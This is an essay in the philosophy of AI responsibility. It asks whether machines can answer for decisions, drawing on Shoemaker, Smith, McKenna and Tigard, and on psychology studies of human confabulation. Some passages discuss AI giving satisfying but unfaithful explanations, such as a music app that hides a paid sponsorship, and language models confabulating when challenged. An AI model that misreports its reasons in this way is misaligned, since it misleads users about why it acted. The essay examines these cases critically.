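# Can AI Systems Answer for Their Decisions? Explanation, Justification and Human Bias

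## What it means to be answerable

Answerability is a form of responsibility. To be answerable for something is to be open to legitimate demands for the reasons behind it, and to be able to reply to them. Patients demand reasons from doctors, employers from staff, and friends from each other. Nobody expects a toddler or a dog to account for the damage it does, even when an adult who did the same damage would be expected to.

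Software now makes or shapes decisions about who gets a loan, a job or parole, and the people affected want to know why. Some philosophers think a machine could partly meet the norm of answering for decisions. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, proposes that designers build certain devices to recognise demands for answers and respond to them. Others hold that only human beings can give reasons. But human accounts of decisions can be biased or invented, and a machine's failure to give a full account counts less against it if people seldom give one either. How far people or machines can answer for decisions depends largely on what counts as an answer.

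### One refusal, five replies

Suppose a woman who runs a small bakery applies online to her bank for a loan to replace an oven. An AI system that the bank trained on its past loans scores her application and refuses it, and no employee reads the file. The letter gives the decision and a phone number. She calls and asks why she was refused.

The employee who picks up might tell her that her short credit history lowered her score, and that a longer one would have changed the decision. That explains what caused the decision. We can explain landslides too, and identifying a cause doesn't yet settle whether anyone is morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused it but may well not be to blame. Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability,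 and Accountability*, points out that "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, since it makes no sense to ask people to justify their height. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, contrasts the person who answers for an act with an eyewitness, who gives a detached report of it, and an employee reading factors off a screen is closer to the eyewitness.

If a human loan officer had turned the baker down, he could have told her that he thought her takings were too seasonal to cover the payments. Philosophers call this a motivating reason, the consideration on which someone acted, whether or not it was a good one. A normative reason is a consideration that actually counts in favour of an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes it as one that a well-informed, impartial observer would accept. In Derek Parfit's example, a man who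 jumps into a canal because of a false belief has a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. If he hasn't noticed that the canal is frozen, he also has a strong normative reason not to jump, but it doesn't motivate him. Similarly, a loan officer who refuses the baker because he misread her accounts has a motivating reason, but the misreading gives him no normative one.

A justification gives reasons why the refusal was right, or at least permissible. Perhaps the repayments would have taken most of her income and left her worse off than she was with the old oven. That could be true even if nobody at the bank had thought of it and the software had not taken it into account. If the system marked her down for her postcode, an employee who tells her so has explained the refusal accurately but has not justified it. A bank can therefore give her a sound justification that played no part in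 the decision, and she has no easy way to tell that it is not the real explanation.

In *A Plea for Excuses*, Austin distinguishes between justifying an act and excusing it. Someone who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong, whereas someone who offers an excuse denies being responsible for it. The bank offers an excuse if it tells the baker that a credit agency sent another customer's file and that no one could have spotted the mix-up. But Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that both replies clear the person who gives them, and that it has proved hard to agree on exactly how they differ. An employee who says "The rules left us no choice" could mean that the rules were right, or only that the employee had no power to depart from them.

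The last possible response is an apology, in which the bank admits that the refusal was wrong and that it was at fault. An apology may give no reasons, but Kiener still counts it as an answer, and thinks that a person sometimes owes only an acknowledgement or an apology.

### Who can be asked for reasons

These replies require different things of whoever gives them. The philosopher David Shoemaker has gone furthest in sorting those requirements. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), he argued that a full theory of responsibility must recognise three distinct conceptions of it, which he later developed in a book, *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015).

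An act is attributable to someone when it expresses her character, meaning what she cares about or has committed herself to, and the fitting responses are admiration or disdain. Answerability concerns her judgement about what was worth doing, which invites approval or disapproval from others and pride or regret in herself. Accountability concerns the regard she showed for other people. Someone who is accountable can fittingly be blamed, praised or sanctioned for how she treated them, and the typical responses are anger and gratitude.

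Shoemaker separates the three because some people seem to fit one and not another. According to Talbert's (2016) review of the book, Shoemaker thinks a psychopath's cruelty can warrant disdain, even though the psychopath is not answerable for judging other people's interests worthless, because he has serious trouble seeing them as reasons. Shoemaker suggests that some autistic people can compare and defend their judgements but lack the kind of empathy that accountability requires. He thinks the reverse is true of some adults with mild intellectual disabilities. Others can fairly demand that they feel what they have done to someone, even though criticism of their moral judgement may be inappropriate.

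His test for answerability is demanding. An agent passes, in the words Tigard quotes, if the agent "could in principle cite his or her 'instead of' reasons", meaning reasons for doing this over the alternatives. Naming something that favoured the act is not enough. The agent must also have been able to see the facts favouring the alternatives as reasons, because otherwise the agent had no real choice between them and nothing to regret later about the option not taken.

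Under this test, a human loan officer must be able to tell the baker why he refused her instead of approving the loan or offering a smaller sum. He has to treat her loyal customers and her record of paying suppliers as points in her favour, and then explain why other considerations outweighed them. A list of the factors that lowered her score gives at most half of that explanation. Engineers could add the factors that raised it and print both lists in the letter, but this would show only that the software responded to those facts. On Shoemaker's account, an answerable agent must be capable of seeing them as reasons, and the lists don't show whether the software can.

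Smith rejects the threefold scheme. In a reply to Shoemaker's article that borrows its title, she argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. To be responsible for something, on her view, is to be open in principle to demands to justify it. In *Deep Responsibility*, Smith describes this as a connection between the person and the thing that makes it intelligible to ask her for justificatory reasons. She can be answerable even if nobody has the standing to ask. She also need not have weighed her reasons consciously, or remember them, so long as there were such reasons and it is fair to expect her to defend them. Smith's example is someone who sincerely professes egalitarian views but still takes an applicant's race as a reason not to hire the applicant. She is answerable for that judgement despite the views she professes.

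Shoemaker and Smith argue largely through examples. Shoemaker describes a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. Her love reveals something deep about her, but he thinks it would be pointless to demand that she justify it. Smith replies that years of shared history do give the mother reasons to care, though Smith admits she cannot prove this. Her better argument is that if people were responsible for whatever explains their conduct, those with obsessive-compulsive disorder would be responsible for having it.

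Smith argues against treating accountability as a separate kind of responsibility, using Shoemaker's story of George, who gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary although they are her least favourite flowers. Shoemaker thinks Martha's quiet disappointment shows that George is merely answerable, whereas her fury if she discovered he was having affairs would show that he was accountable. Smith asks the reader to imagine that Martha finally loses her temper over the carnations. George has done nothing different, so her outburst cannot have changed the kind of responsibility he bears. This argument works well against any attempt to define accountability by the reaction it provokes. It is weaker against the version in Shoemaker's book, which bases accountability on a capacity for empathy that some people lack.

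This disagreement affects whether a machine can be answerable. If Smith is right, anything answerable for a wrong is also open to blame for it, so anyone who finds it absurd to blame a credit-scoring program has reason to doubt that the program can answer for anything. On Shoemaker's account, an agent could be answerable for its judgements even if it made no sense to be angry at it.

### An answer as a turn in a conversation

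Shoemaker and Smith both concentrate on the person who answers. McKenna, in *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), also considers the people to whom that person answers. He models responsibility on a conversation, and Russell (2017), reviewing the book, sets out its three stages, given here with McKenna's terms. Someone does something morally significant (the moral contribution). Others respond with blame or a challenge (the moral address). The person who acted then gives an account that may include excuses or justifications (the moral account), and the exchange can continue.

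In another review, Cogley (2013) retells McKenna's own example of an office quarrel. Leslie tells a joke that contains a racial slur. Her friend Daphne tells her the joke was reprehensible, storms off, and leaves her out of their usual lunch. Daphne's reaction calls for a reply, and Leslie can now apologise, defend herself or make things worse.

The analogy also supports the claim that moral agents must be able to understand how others respond to them. A speaker who could not understand replies would have a poor grasp of what her own words meant to others. Similarly, McKenna thinks that to act responsibly, a person must be able to follow the challenges others put to her, and even to make such challenges herself. Someone with a severe enough impairment cannot make the opening move in a moral exchange, because nothing she does comes from a will with the right sort of moral quality. By that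 standard, a program that prints a paragraph about a refused loan has none of these abilities, even though its output resembles a moral account.

Critics have found the model too tidy. Russell objects that blame can be entirely justified even when the way someone expresses it prevents any dialogue, so blame and its expression need separate defences. In *A dialectical model of moral address* (2016), Botting raises the case of an absent wrongdoer who cannot hear the blame. McKenna treats the face-to-face exchange as the central case and the others as resembling it to varying degrees. That may be a fair way to treat blaming the dead, but it is less satisfactory for the baker, who has a current complaint and has so far received only a form letter.

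Still, the model shows that an answer replies to a particular challenge, which a definition of answerability can miss. If the baker suspects that her postcode counted against her, she needs to hear about the postcode, but if she wants to apply again in the spring, she needs to know what to change. A true statement about her credit history could meet one of these needs but not the other.

### Learning machines and the responsibility gap

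The employee on the phone may be unable to help her with either, partly because of how engineers build such systems. In a conventional program, a programmer writes every rule, such as "refuse the loan if income is below a certain level". Anyone who can read the code can find the rule, check it and change it. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples. In a common design, the neural network, engineers supply records of past loans and their outcomes, and a training procedure gradually adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the output is close to the known results. The result is a very long table of weights, and no line in it can be read as a lending rule.

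In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) observed that a network can learn distinctions that its trainers could not write down as a procedure. He wrote that they could find out what it had learned only indirectly, by feeding in test cases and watching the output. Researchers have since found ways of looking inside trained networks, so "only" is now too strong, but raw weights still don't explain a decision to a customer. Some systems also keep adjusting themselves after every decision. Kroll and colleagues, quoted by Tigard, warn that even the source code and data are not enough to reproduce what happened in those systems. Not all software has these limits. Matthias himself pointed to older expert systems, which store their knowledge as explicit rules that anyone can inspect and correct. A bank that cannot tell why its software refused a loan has therefore chosen a technique with that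 drawback.

Matthias argued that people are responsible for something only if they know the relevant facts and have control over what they do. With ordinary products, the manufacturer passes control to the user through the instructions. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Responsibility is harder to assign when machines learn. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The operator did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation in ways that no one could predict. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face what he called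 the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

The argument is weaker for the bank than for the lift. Matthias conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be at fault for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, and a bank could similarly be at fault for using a system without understanding its limits. His strongest cases also involve machines that keep learning while in use, so any test of them soon goes out of date. A bank can freeze its system after training and test it on thousands of old applications before any customer depends on it.

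In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias identified only one of four gaps. His concerns culpability, or who deserves blame, and they note that large bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machine learning. A second arises when a doctor cannot explain a diagnosis to her patient because opaque software contributed to it. They call this a gap in moral accountability, but the duty they describe, to answer other people's why-questions, is what Shoemaker and Smith would call answerability. The third arises when public agencies cannot explain their decisions to citizens, and the fourth when engineers or users lose sight of their own duty to prevent harm.

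Separating these gaps matters for the baker because she may accept that no one at the bank behaved badly and still not have been told why she cannot have the loan. Kiener goes further and argues for "strict" answerability, under which people can owe an answer for harm they caused without any fault. Even someone who doubts that can see that having no one to blame does not answer her question.

### What an answer needs

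These accounts give five conditions for being answerable. A single party does not have to meet all five. For example, software might hold the record of a decision while a manager has the authority to change it.

Whoever replies needs to know what happened. An employee who sees only a score can recite the bank's general lending criteria, but cannot tell the baker what decided her case. The amount of detail needed varies. Kiener discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Where everyone already knows the driver was not at fault, Kiener thinks it can be enough for him to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. A woman who plans to reapply for a loan needs a much more detailed answer.

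The reply must also be truthful. In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf (2026) asks that people who explain themselves be sincere and tell the truth about why they acted. A sincere reply can still be inaccurate, as when the employee repeats in good faith an account that is wrong. With a machine, outsiders can check only the reply's accuracy. Kropf thinks current systems approximate sincerity only in a minimal sense.

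An explanation has to be relevant to the person asking. The full table of weights would be complete but useless to the baker, though an auditor might find it useful. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whose work Tigard draws on, calls the person affected by an action the "responsibility patient" and insists that the agent must be able to explain the action to that person. Kropf adds that people whose interests have suffered have a stronger claim to an explanation than bystanders do.

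Being answerable also requires justification. Kropf imagines a patient who hurts another and explains that hurting people is fun. Her reply is clear and honest, but it does not justify what she did. The baker is likewise owed an account of why it was acceptable to refuse her on the grounds the system used, or an admission that it was not.

Finally, someone has to take responsibility for the answer. McKenna's conversation breaks off if nobody can take the next turn, which may be an apology, a correction or a promise. Suppose the baker proves that the credit file belonged to another customer. She then needs someone with the power to reopen the application, and an employee who can only read out the score again can't help her.

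## The argument that machines can answer, and answer better than people

When the baker phones her bank, a person has to speak for the software. In three papers, the philosopher Daniel Tigard considers whether people could put such questions to some machines directly. He doesn't think machines are moral agents, and his proposal is interesting largely because it tries not to assume that they are.

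Tigard began with a reply to Matthias, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), which denies that learning machines open a gap in responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) summarises the reasoning. If people can trace a harm to a human being, such as a manager who ignored a warning, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, it was a mistake to demand that somebody bear responsibility. Matthias could reply that this only renames the problem. The executive stuck in the lift could once have held an operator or a manufacturer responsible. Now he can hold neither responsible, and learning that his demand was a mistake doesn't help him.

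Tigard also suggests that some machines may bear some kinds of responsibility, which Danaher finds more controversial. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) looks for general ways of holding very different things responsible, and admits that these fall short of the responsibility people ascribe to one another. He mentions companies, which we punish with fines even though they are unlikely to respond to punishment as a person would.

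In his paper on the severance problem, also from 2021, Tigard limits the claim to answering the demand to know why something happened. He sets aside blame because very often nobody deserves punishment for what a machine did, and character because a machine's behaviour is unlikely to express one.

### The severance problem

The severance problem comes from John Danaher's book *Automation and Utopia* (2019). Danaher argues that people can live flourishing and meaningful lives only if their actions have a significant connection to how things turn out, for themselves and for the wider world. Automation, now widely available, severs that connection and so undermines people's capacity to live such lives.

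Danaher mainly has achievements in mind, such as finishing a marathon. Tigard thinks the loss also shows up in much smaller things. People used to know their way around town and remember their friends' birthdays, and now they let a phone do both. When a device does something they can't account for, they understand a little less of what goes on around them. He finds an early version of the worry in the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who wrote in 1984 that technology moves people "from engagement to diversion".

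One remedy is to switch the devices off from time to time. Danaher explores the opposite, in which people develop skills and friendships in virtual worlds. Tigard wants something in between, where people keep their devices but can question them. This is partly why he is reluctant to follow Coeckelbergh's recommendation to send every question to a human representative. People spend their days with the devices and hardly ever meet the developers.

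Psychologists would have to determine whether replies from a machine would make anyone feel more connected to the world, and Tigard calls for research on which users would benefit. He expects that some people won't notice any severance and others will notice it but not care.

### A song, some lights and a car

Tigard defines technological answerability as a system's capacity to recognise human demands for answers and to respond accordingly. A device would need microphones or cameras to pick up the question, a trained model to identify what this user wants to know, and a voice or screen for the reply. Chatbots can now recognise a "why" question and produce a fluent response, so the open issue is what responding "accordingly" requires.

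Tigard first imagines a music app playing him a record he loves by a band he has never heard of. He asks why the app recommended it. The reply might be that he seemed to like similar music in the past, or that the record label had paid for a sponsorship aimed at listeners like him. In another example, an elderly woman notices the lights in her house dimming and asks her robotic assistant why. It replies that she sleeps better when night-time conditions start at 19:00. In a third, someone in a self-driving car wants to know why the engine shuts off at red lights and why other cars accelerate faster. The answer is that the designers put fuel efficiency first.

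The music app and the car both give causes, but the car's reply traces the car's behaviour to a decision by its designers, so any reasons behind that decision are theirs. The reply about the lights comes closest to a justification, since it names a benefit to the woman. It is a good justification only if she does sleep better and cares more about that than about reading until nine. She might well want to dispute this, and Tigard says that how long a device could keep up such a conversation depends on the state of the technology.

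Tigard distinguishes answers of this sort from technical explanations. Researchers in explainable AI try to give details or reasons that make a system's functioning clear, but they have found it hard to define "clear" because it varies with the audience. Tigard thinks users want an answer, which can be an explanation, an excuse, a justification or a simple acknowledgement, and seldom want to know which nodes of a network a signal passed through. In his example, a friend asks a man why he always chews with his mouth open. "Sorry, I have a cold" is a much better answer than "Because I need to breathe while eating", which is accurate but unhelpful.

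This makes technological answerability easier to build but lowers the standard for an answer. Tigard writes that satisfying answers are "not limited to the precise reasons for which the agent acted". Suppose the label did pay for the song, but the app mentions only the listener's taste for similar music. He may have that taste, and he will probably be content with the reply, but he now has the wrong idea of why he is hearing the song. The answer satisfies him but is not faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an account matches the process that produced the decision.

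Tigard limits his proposal in several ways. He intends it for select devices, such as robotic assistants and personal AI programs, that one person uses directly and regularly. The bank's scoring system isn't like that, since the baker may encounter it only once. He mentions that a loan applicant may want to know whether irrelevant factors counted, but he doesn't design the function around such cases. He also doesn't claim that anyone ought to build it. A device that can answer may also deceive its users, make them dependent on it or take decisions away from them, and then it would isolate them further from the world. He suggests, as one safeguard, keeping machine replies recognisably different from human ones. That would stop the elderly woman from mistaking her assistant for a person, but it wouldn't help the man with the music app, who already knows he is talking to software.

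### The parity argument

An obvious objection to all this is that machines can't give adequate reasons for what they do. Tigard answers it on page 602 of his 2020 paper, in a passage that Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, quote and criticise. Fully functional adults, he writes, "also fail to provide adequate reasons for their decisions". He gives the example of implicit biases, which are attitudes that affect people's judgements without their noticing. Yet this "has not stopped us from demanding answers from them". The argument can be set out in steps:

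1. Machines fail to give adequate reasons for their decisions.
2. Adults also fail to give adequate reasons, for instance because of implicit bias.
3. People still demand answers from adults.
4. So a failure to give adequate reasons is not enough to put anyone, or anything, beyond such demands.
5. So it is not enough to put machines beyond them.

Tigard makes the claims about adults himself, citing the philosophers John Doris and Manuel Vargas for the one about bias. The claim about machines is the objection he is answering. He leaves the reader to draw the two conclusions from the comparison.

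Even if the argument works, it only removes one reason to disqualify machines and gives no reason to include them among those we ask for reasons. Toddlers and dogs also fail to give adequate reasons, and nobody concludes from this that we should ask them for any.

Failing to do something is also different from being unable to do it. A loan officer who is biased against the baker's part of town may give a poor account of his decision on Monday and a better one on Tuesday, after a colleague has challenged him. Shoemaker's test depends only on what an agent could in principle cite, so the loan officer can pass it despite his first account. If a program can't see anything as a reason, it lacks the ability altogether, and human lapses don't excuse that.

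Vallor and Vierkant object to the way Tigard uses his sources. Doris, Vargas and others who share their view think it is a problem that people keep demanding answers from one another when the answers are so poor. Some philosophers have concluded from the same psychological research that human beings may not be responsible agents. Parity between people and machines would then mean that neither can answer, which is not what Tigard wants. He comes close to this difficulty in a note to *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, which remarks that, judging by research on implicit bias, very few of us are moral agents in the robust sense. That could be a reason to relax the standard or to doubt that most people meet it.

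Another reply comes from *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a paper in medical AI ethics. It grants that people may be unable to present their own reasons, but denies that this puts them level with machines. We know a lot about the social norms and habits behind human decisions, so we can often find an explanation that the decision-maker didn't give. If staff at the bank have avoided lending in one district for years, a lawyer could discover this from the bank's records, whatever the loan officer believes about his own motives. This is an advantage for human decisions, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. The bank trained its software on the same staff's past loan decisions, so the lawyer's discovery may help explain the software's decisions too.

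### Holding something responsible and being responsible

The parity argument uses premises about what people do to support a conclusion about what it makes sense for them to do. That inference may be a mistake, depending on what responsibility is.

Many philosophers have treated responsibility as a property of the agent. According to Vallor and Vierkant, these philosophers first work out which capacities a responsible agent has, such as knowledge of what she is doing and control over it, and then see who has them. On this view, it is right to hold someone responsible only if she is already responsible.

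The alternative is to begin with the practice. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson started from the resentment, gratitude and indignation with which people hold one another responsible in their relationships. Vargas and the philosopher Victoria McGeer have since argued that the practice is justified because it helps people become responsible agents. When a father asks his four-year-old why she hit her brother, his question is a kind of pretence if responsibility is a property she doesn't yet have. On the practice view, the question makes sense because being asked for reasons is part of how she will learn to have them.

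Tigard's argument depends on something like the practice view. He accepts that machines aren't moral agents and don't have reasons as people do. If responsibility is a property, those concessions imply that machines lack it, and the reply about the lights is just a status message. But *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* describes responsibility as "a dynamic and flexible process" that can take in new technology. Likewise, in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard focuses on how and where people direct their responsibility practices. On this view, demanding answers from a machine that isn't responsible in the full sense can be worthwhile, provided the practice does some good.

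Vallor and Vierkant object that Tigard has no clear account of what justifies our responsibility practices. They would accept new responsibility practices for machines only if these led, over time, to more responsible agency among the people and systems involved. They doubt that this will be easy, because a machine has nothing at stake in the exchange.

The severance paper offers a different kind of justification, based on the benefit to the user. The woman who can ask about her lights understands her own house better. But a sticker on the timer reading "Lights dim at 19:00 to help you sleep" would give her much of the same benefit, and nobody would call a sticker answerable. Tigard says that people can have satisfying interactions even with inanimate objects. That may be true, but it makes it harder to see why her exchange with the lights should count as a form of responsibility.

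His best response is that a device can change. If the woman complains, the assistant can leave the lights on later the next evening. According to Vallor and Vierkant, he thinks people can demand that machines do better in future. This resembles part of what people achieve by holding each other responsible, but while it gives her a reason to complain to the machine, it doesn't yet give her a reason to believe what it tells her.

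### From parity to superiority

A more ambitious argument claims that a well-designed machine could give a more complete account of its decisions than a person can:

1. People often don't know the real reasons for which they acted, so their accounts leave things out or invent them.
2. Engineers can record everything that contributes to a machine's decision.
3. They can build the machine to report from that record whenever someone asks.
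4. The machine has no bias or pride to distort its report.
5. So a well-designed machine could give a more complete account of its decisions than a person can.

Vallor and Vierkant note that the reasons people give when asked may be confabulated, meaning invented but sincerely offered, or may leave out morally significant parts of the real story. Tigard gives a music app as an example of a machine that reports the causes of its output, so he would presumably accept that engineers can build such a machine. But he doesn't claim that engineers can record everything or that machines are free of distortion, and he doesn't conclude that machines answer better than people.

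Tigard leans against the view that machines could answer better than people. He writes that technological answerability "cannot, and likely should not, precisely resemble human answerability", and he treats human answerability as the model for devices to approximate. He doesn't aim for complete explanations either, since he thinks people often neither need nor want them. The passage in the 2020 paper compares machines with people only to show that both fall short. Citing Tigard for the claim that machines could answer better therefore requires an inference he doesn't make.

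The listener comes closest to getting a better answer from an app when a song is sponsored. A record shop assistant who earns a commission on certain albums has a motive to hide it, while an app could disclose the label's payment every time. But the company that takes the label's money also decides what the app discloses, so the listener gets the better answer only if the company chooses to give it.

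The parity and superiority arguments can't both apply to the same machine, because the first assumes that it fails to give adequate reasons and the second that it gives very full ones. Both assume that people explain themselves badly, so evidence from psychologists that people usually explain themselves well would seriously weaken both. If machines turned out to give poor accounts, only the superiority argument would fail.

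### What the superiority argument needs

The system must first have access to its own process. Even when the decision and the reply come from the same device, the program that writes the reply may be separate from the one that made the decision, and may receive only the result. It would then have no more information about the decision than the employee who reads the baker her score. Tigard's robotic assistant could tell the woman that she sleeps better with the lights down when the real cause was a faulty switch. Systems that update themselves after each decision, which Kroll and colleagues warn about, pose another difficulty, because a record of the system as it is today may not fit the decision it made last week.

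The system must also report truthfully what it has access to. A music app could hold a complete record of the sponsorship deal and still be designed to mention only the listener's tastes. Tigard counts so many kinds of reply as answers that an app could meet his definition of technological answerability without meeting this condition.

The system also has to lack the distortions that affect people. Vallor and Vierkant point out that language models such as ChatGPT often confabulate when users challenge them to explain their mistakes, which is the same fault that was supposed to put people at a disadvantage. Showing that a machine has no pride to protect would not be enough either, because it could be free of every human bias and still have faults that people don't have.

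Finally, it must give reasons as well as causes. Better engineering may not be able to remove this difficulty. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that what a machine "asserts" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. Kropf is more open to answerable robots but still requires an orientation toward moral standards. If the bank's software could show the baker exactly how much her postcode had lowered her score, she would learn more than most loan officers could tell her about their own thinking, but that wouldn't justify the refusal.

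## How well people account for their own decisions

The parity and superiority arguments assume that people explain their own decisions badly, and psychologists have been testing this since the 1930s. They typically introduce something that influences a choice, ask people why they chose as they did, and compare the answers with the actual influence.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. People know what they prefer, but according to Nisbett and Wilson, they explain why as an onlooker would, by naming a cause that seems plausible.

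In their best-known study, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to look at everything before choosing. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it could have played a part when asked directly.

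Nisbett and Wilson also had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the share of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters suggested that the word pairs had had an effect, about a third agreed that they probably had. Even those students may not have had insight into the cause, because for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than the pairs could have influenced.

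People can also report influences that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting it made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it could only guess what effect it would have, and their guesses were much the same as the other students' reports. This similarity is good evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's theory.

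An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, supports the same conclusion. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier gave some people a useless hint beforehand, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

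Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged looking for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The choice of situations still matters. Someone who has to name the best of four identical pairs of stockings has no good reason to give, while a loan officer comparing two different files usually has real differences to base a decision on.

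### Defending a choice they did not make

The position of the stockings influenced the shoppers as a group, but nobody could tell which individual shoppers it had swayed. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to avoid this problem. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. On three of those trials, he used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

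After the researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, 354 swaps remained. Participants noticed 13% of them at the time, and no more than 26% when the count included every swap they later claimed to have suspected. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked quite different. Unlimited time to choose helped a little, but participants still noticed no more than 27% of swaps at the time, even with dissimilar faces. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness.

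Most participants went on to explain why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so they must have been confabulated. Others still described the face the participant had originally chosen. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many of the remaining explanations were so general that they could have applied to either face.

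Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. Shoppers chose between two samples, and the researchers secretly switched the contents of the containers. The shoppers then tried what they believed was their favourite again and explained what they liked about it. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

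If people can defend a choice they never made as fluently as one they did make, a listener can't judge an explanation by how confident or detailed it is. Speakers can't judge their own explanations well either. 84% of the participants who missed every swapped photograph said they would have noticed such a trick.

It is harder to say how often people invent reasons when nobody has tricked them. The participants had no reason to be suspicious and nothing at stake, and the researchers were sure that most would have noticed the swaps if told to look for them. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading in which people normally confabulate, and any claim that they report their reasons truthfully has to be argued for. Their experiment can't settle whether this is right, because nobody knows the real reasons behind the choices the researchers didn't swap.

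### Seeing bias in other people

Being wrong about a choice of jam does little harm, but it is more serious when a loan officer sincerely says that an applicant's background didn't affect his decision when it did.

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their ratings averaged 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. Stanford students might be right to think they reason better than most people, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, with averages of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates. Travellers at San Francisco airport also rated themselves less biased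 than the other people there.

Vanity alone doesn't explain the blind spot, because the students who compared themselves with classmates didn't claim to procrastinate less, to be calmer about public speaking or to be better at estimating how long their work would take. People notice those failings in themselves, at least afterwards. The first group of students thought their parents, too, were less biased than the average American, so the blind spot isn't strictly about the self.

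Telling people about a bias did little to correct it. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves better than average read how the tendency to do so could have affected their ratings, but they still insisted that the ratings were accurate. In another, participants took a test of social intelligence and then judged its validity. They thought a peer's judgment of the test was self-serving but their own was objective, even though it was just as self-serving.

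Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) replicated the effect in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*. They registered their plans in advance and repeated two of the original experiments with a total of 969 people. Participants again rated themselves less biased than others, by about one standard deviation, which is a large difference in this kind of research.

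Pronin (2007) later attributed part of the blind spot to how people check themselves for bias. They look inward and rely heavily on what they find, although bias tends to operate unconsciously. A loan officer who looks inward and finds no prejudice against the baker's part of town has therefore learned very little. His manager would learn more by comparing his decisions on similar applications from different parts of town.

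### What people get right

Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and they also questioned the statistics. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) describes a way to test whether people have inside knowledge of their own reasons. Researchers compare people's accounts with the guesses of outsiders who know only the general situation. If the people who acted are no more accurate than the outsiders, they probably have no private source of information. Nisbett ran such a comparison with Nancy Bellows and took the results to support his view. Critics who reanalysed the results found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking.

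A philosophical objection is that the stockings study tests the wrong thing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused introspection on a decision with knowledge of what caused it. Suppose a shopper chose the right-hand pair because she thought it felt softer. She could report this motivating reason accurately without knowing that the pair felt softer only because of where it lay. The distinction is fair, so the study doesn't prove that shoppers were wrong about everything that went through their minds. But it is less help to someone affected by another person's decision. If the loan officer thought the baker's accounts looked untidy only because he had seen her address first, the baker needs to know about the address.

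Some of the other evidence for hidden influences has held up badly. Vallor and Vierkant include priming effects among the psychological findings that challenge the picture of people as conscious, rational agents. In these effects, brief exposure to a word or image supposedly changes what people do. National flags, for instance, were reported to move voters towards central parties, and disgusting faces to change moral judgements. They note that researchers still dispute how well such findings replicate and how much they matter outside the laboratory.

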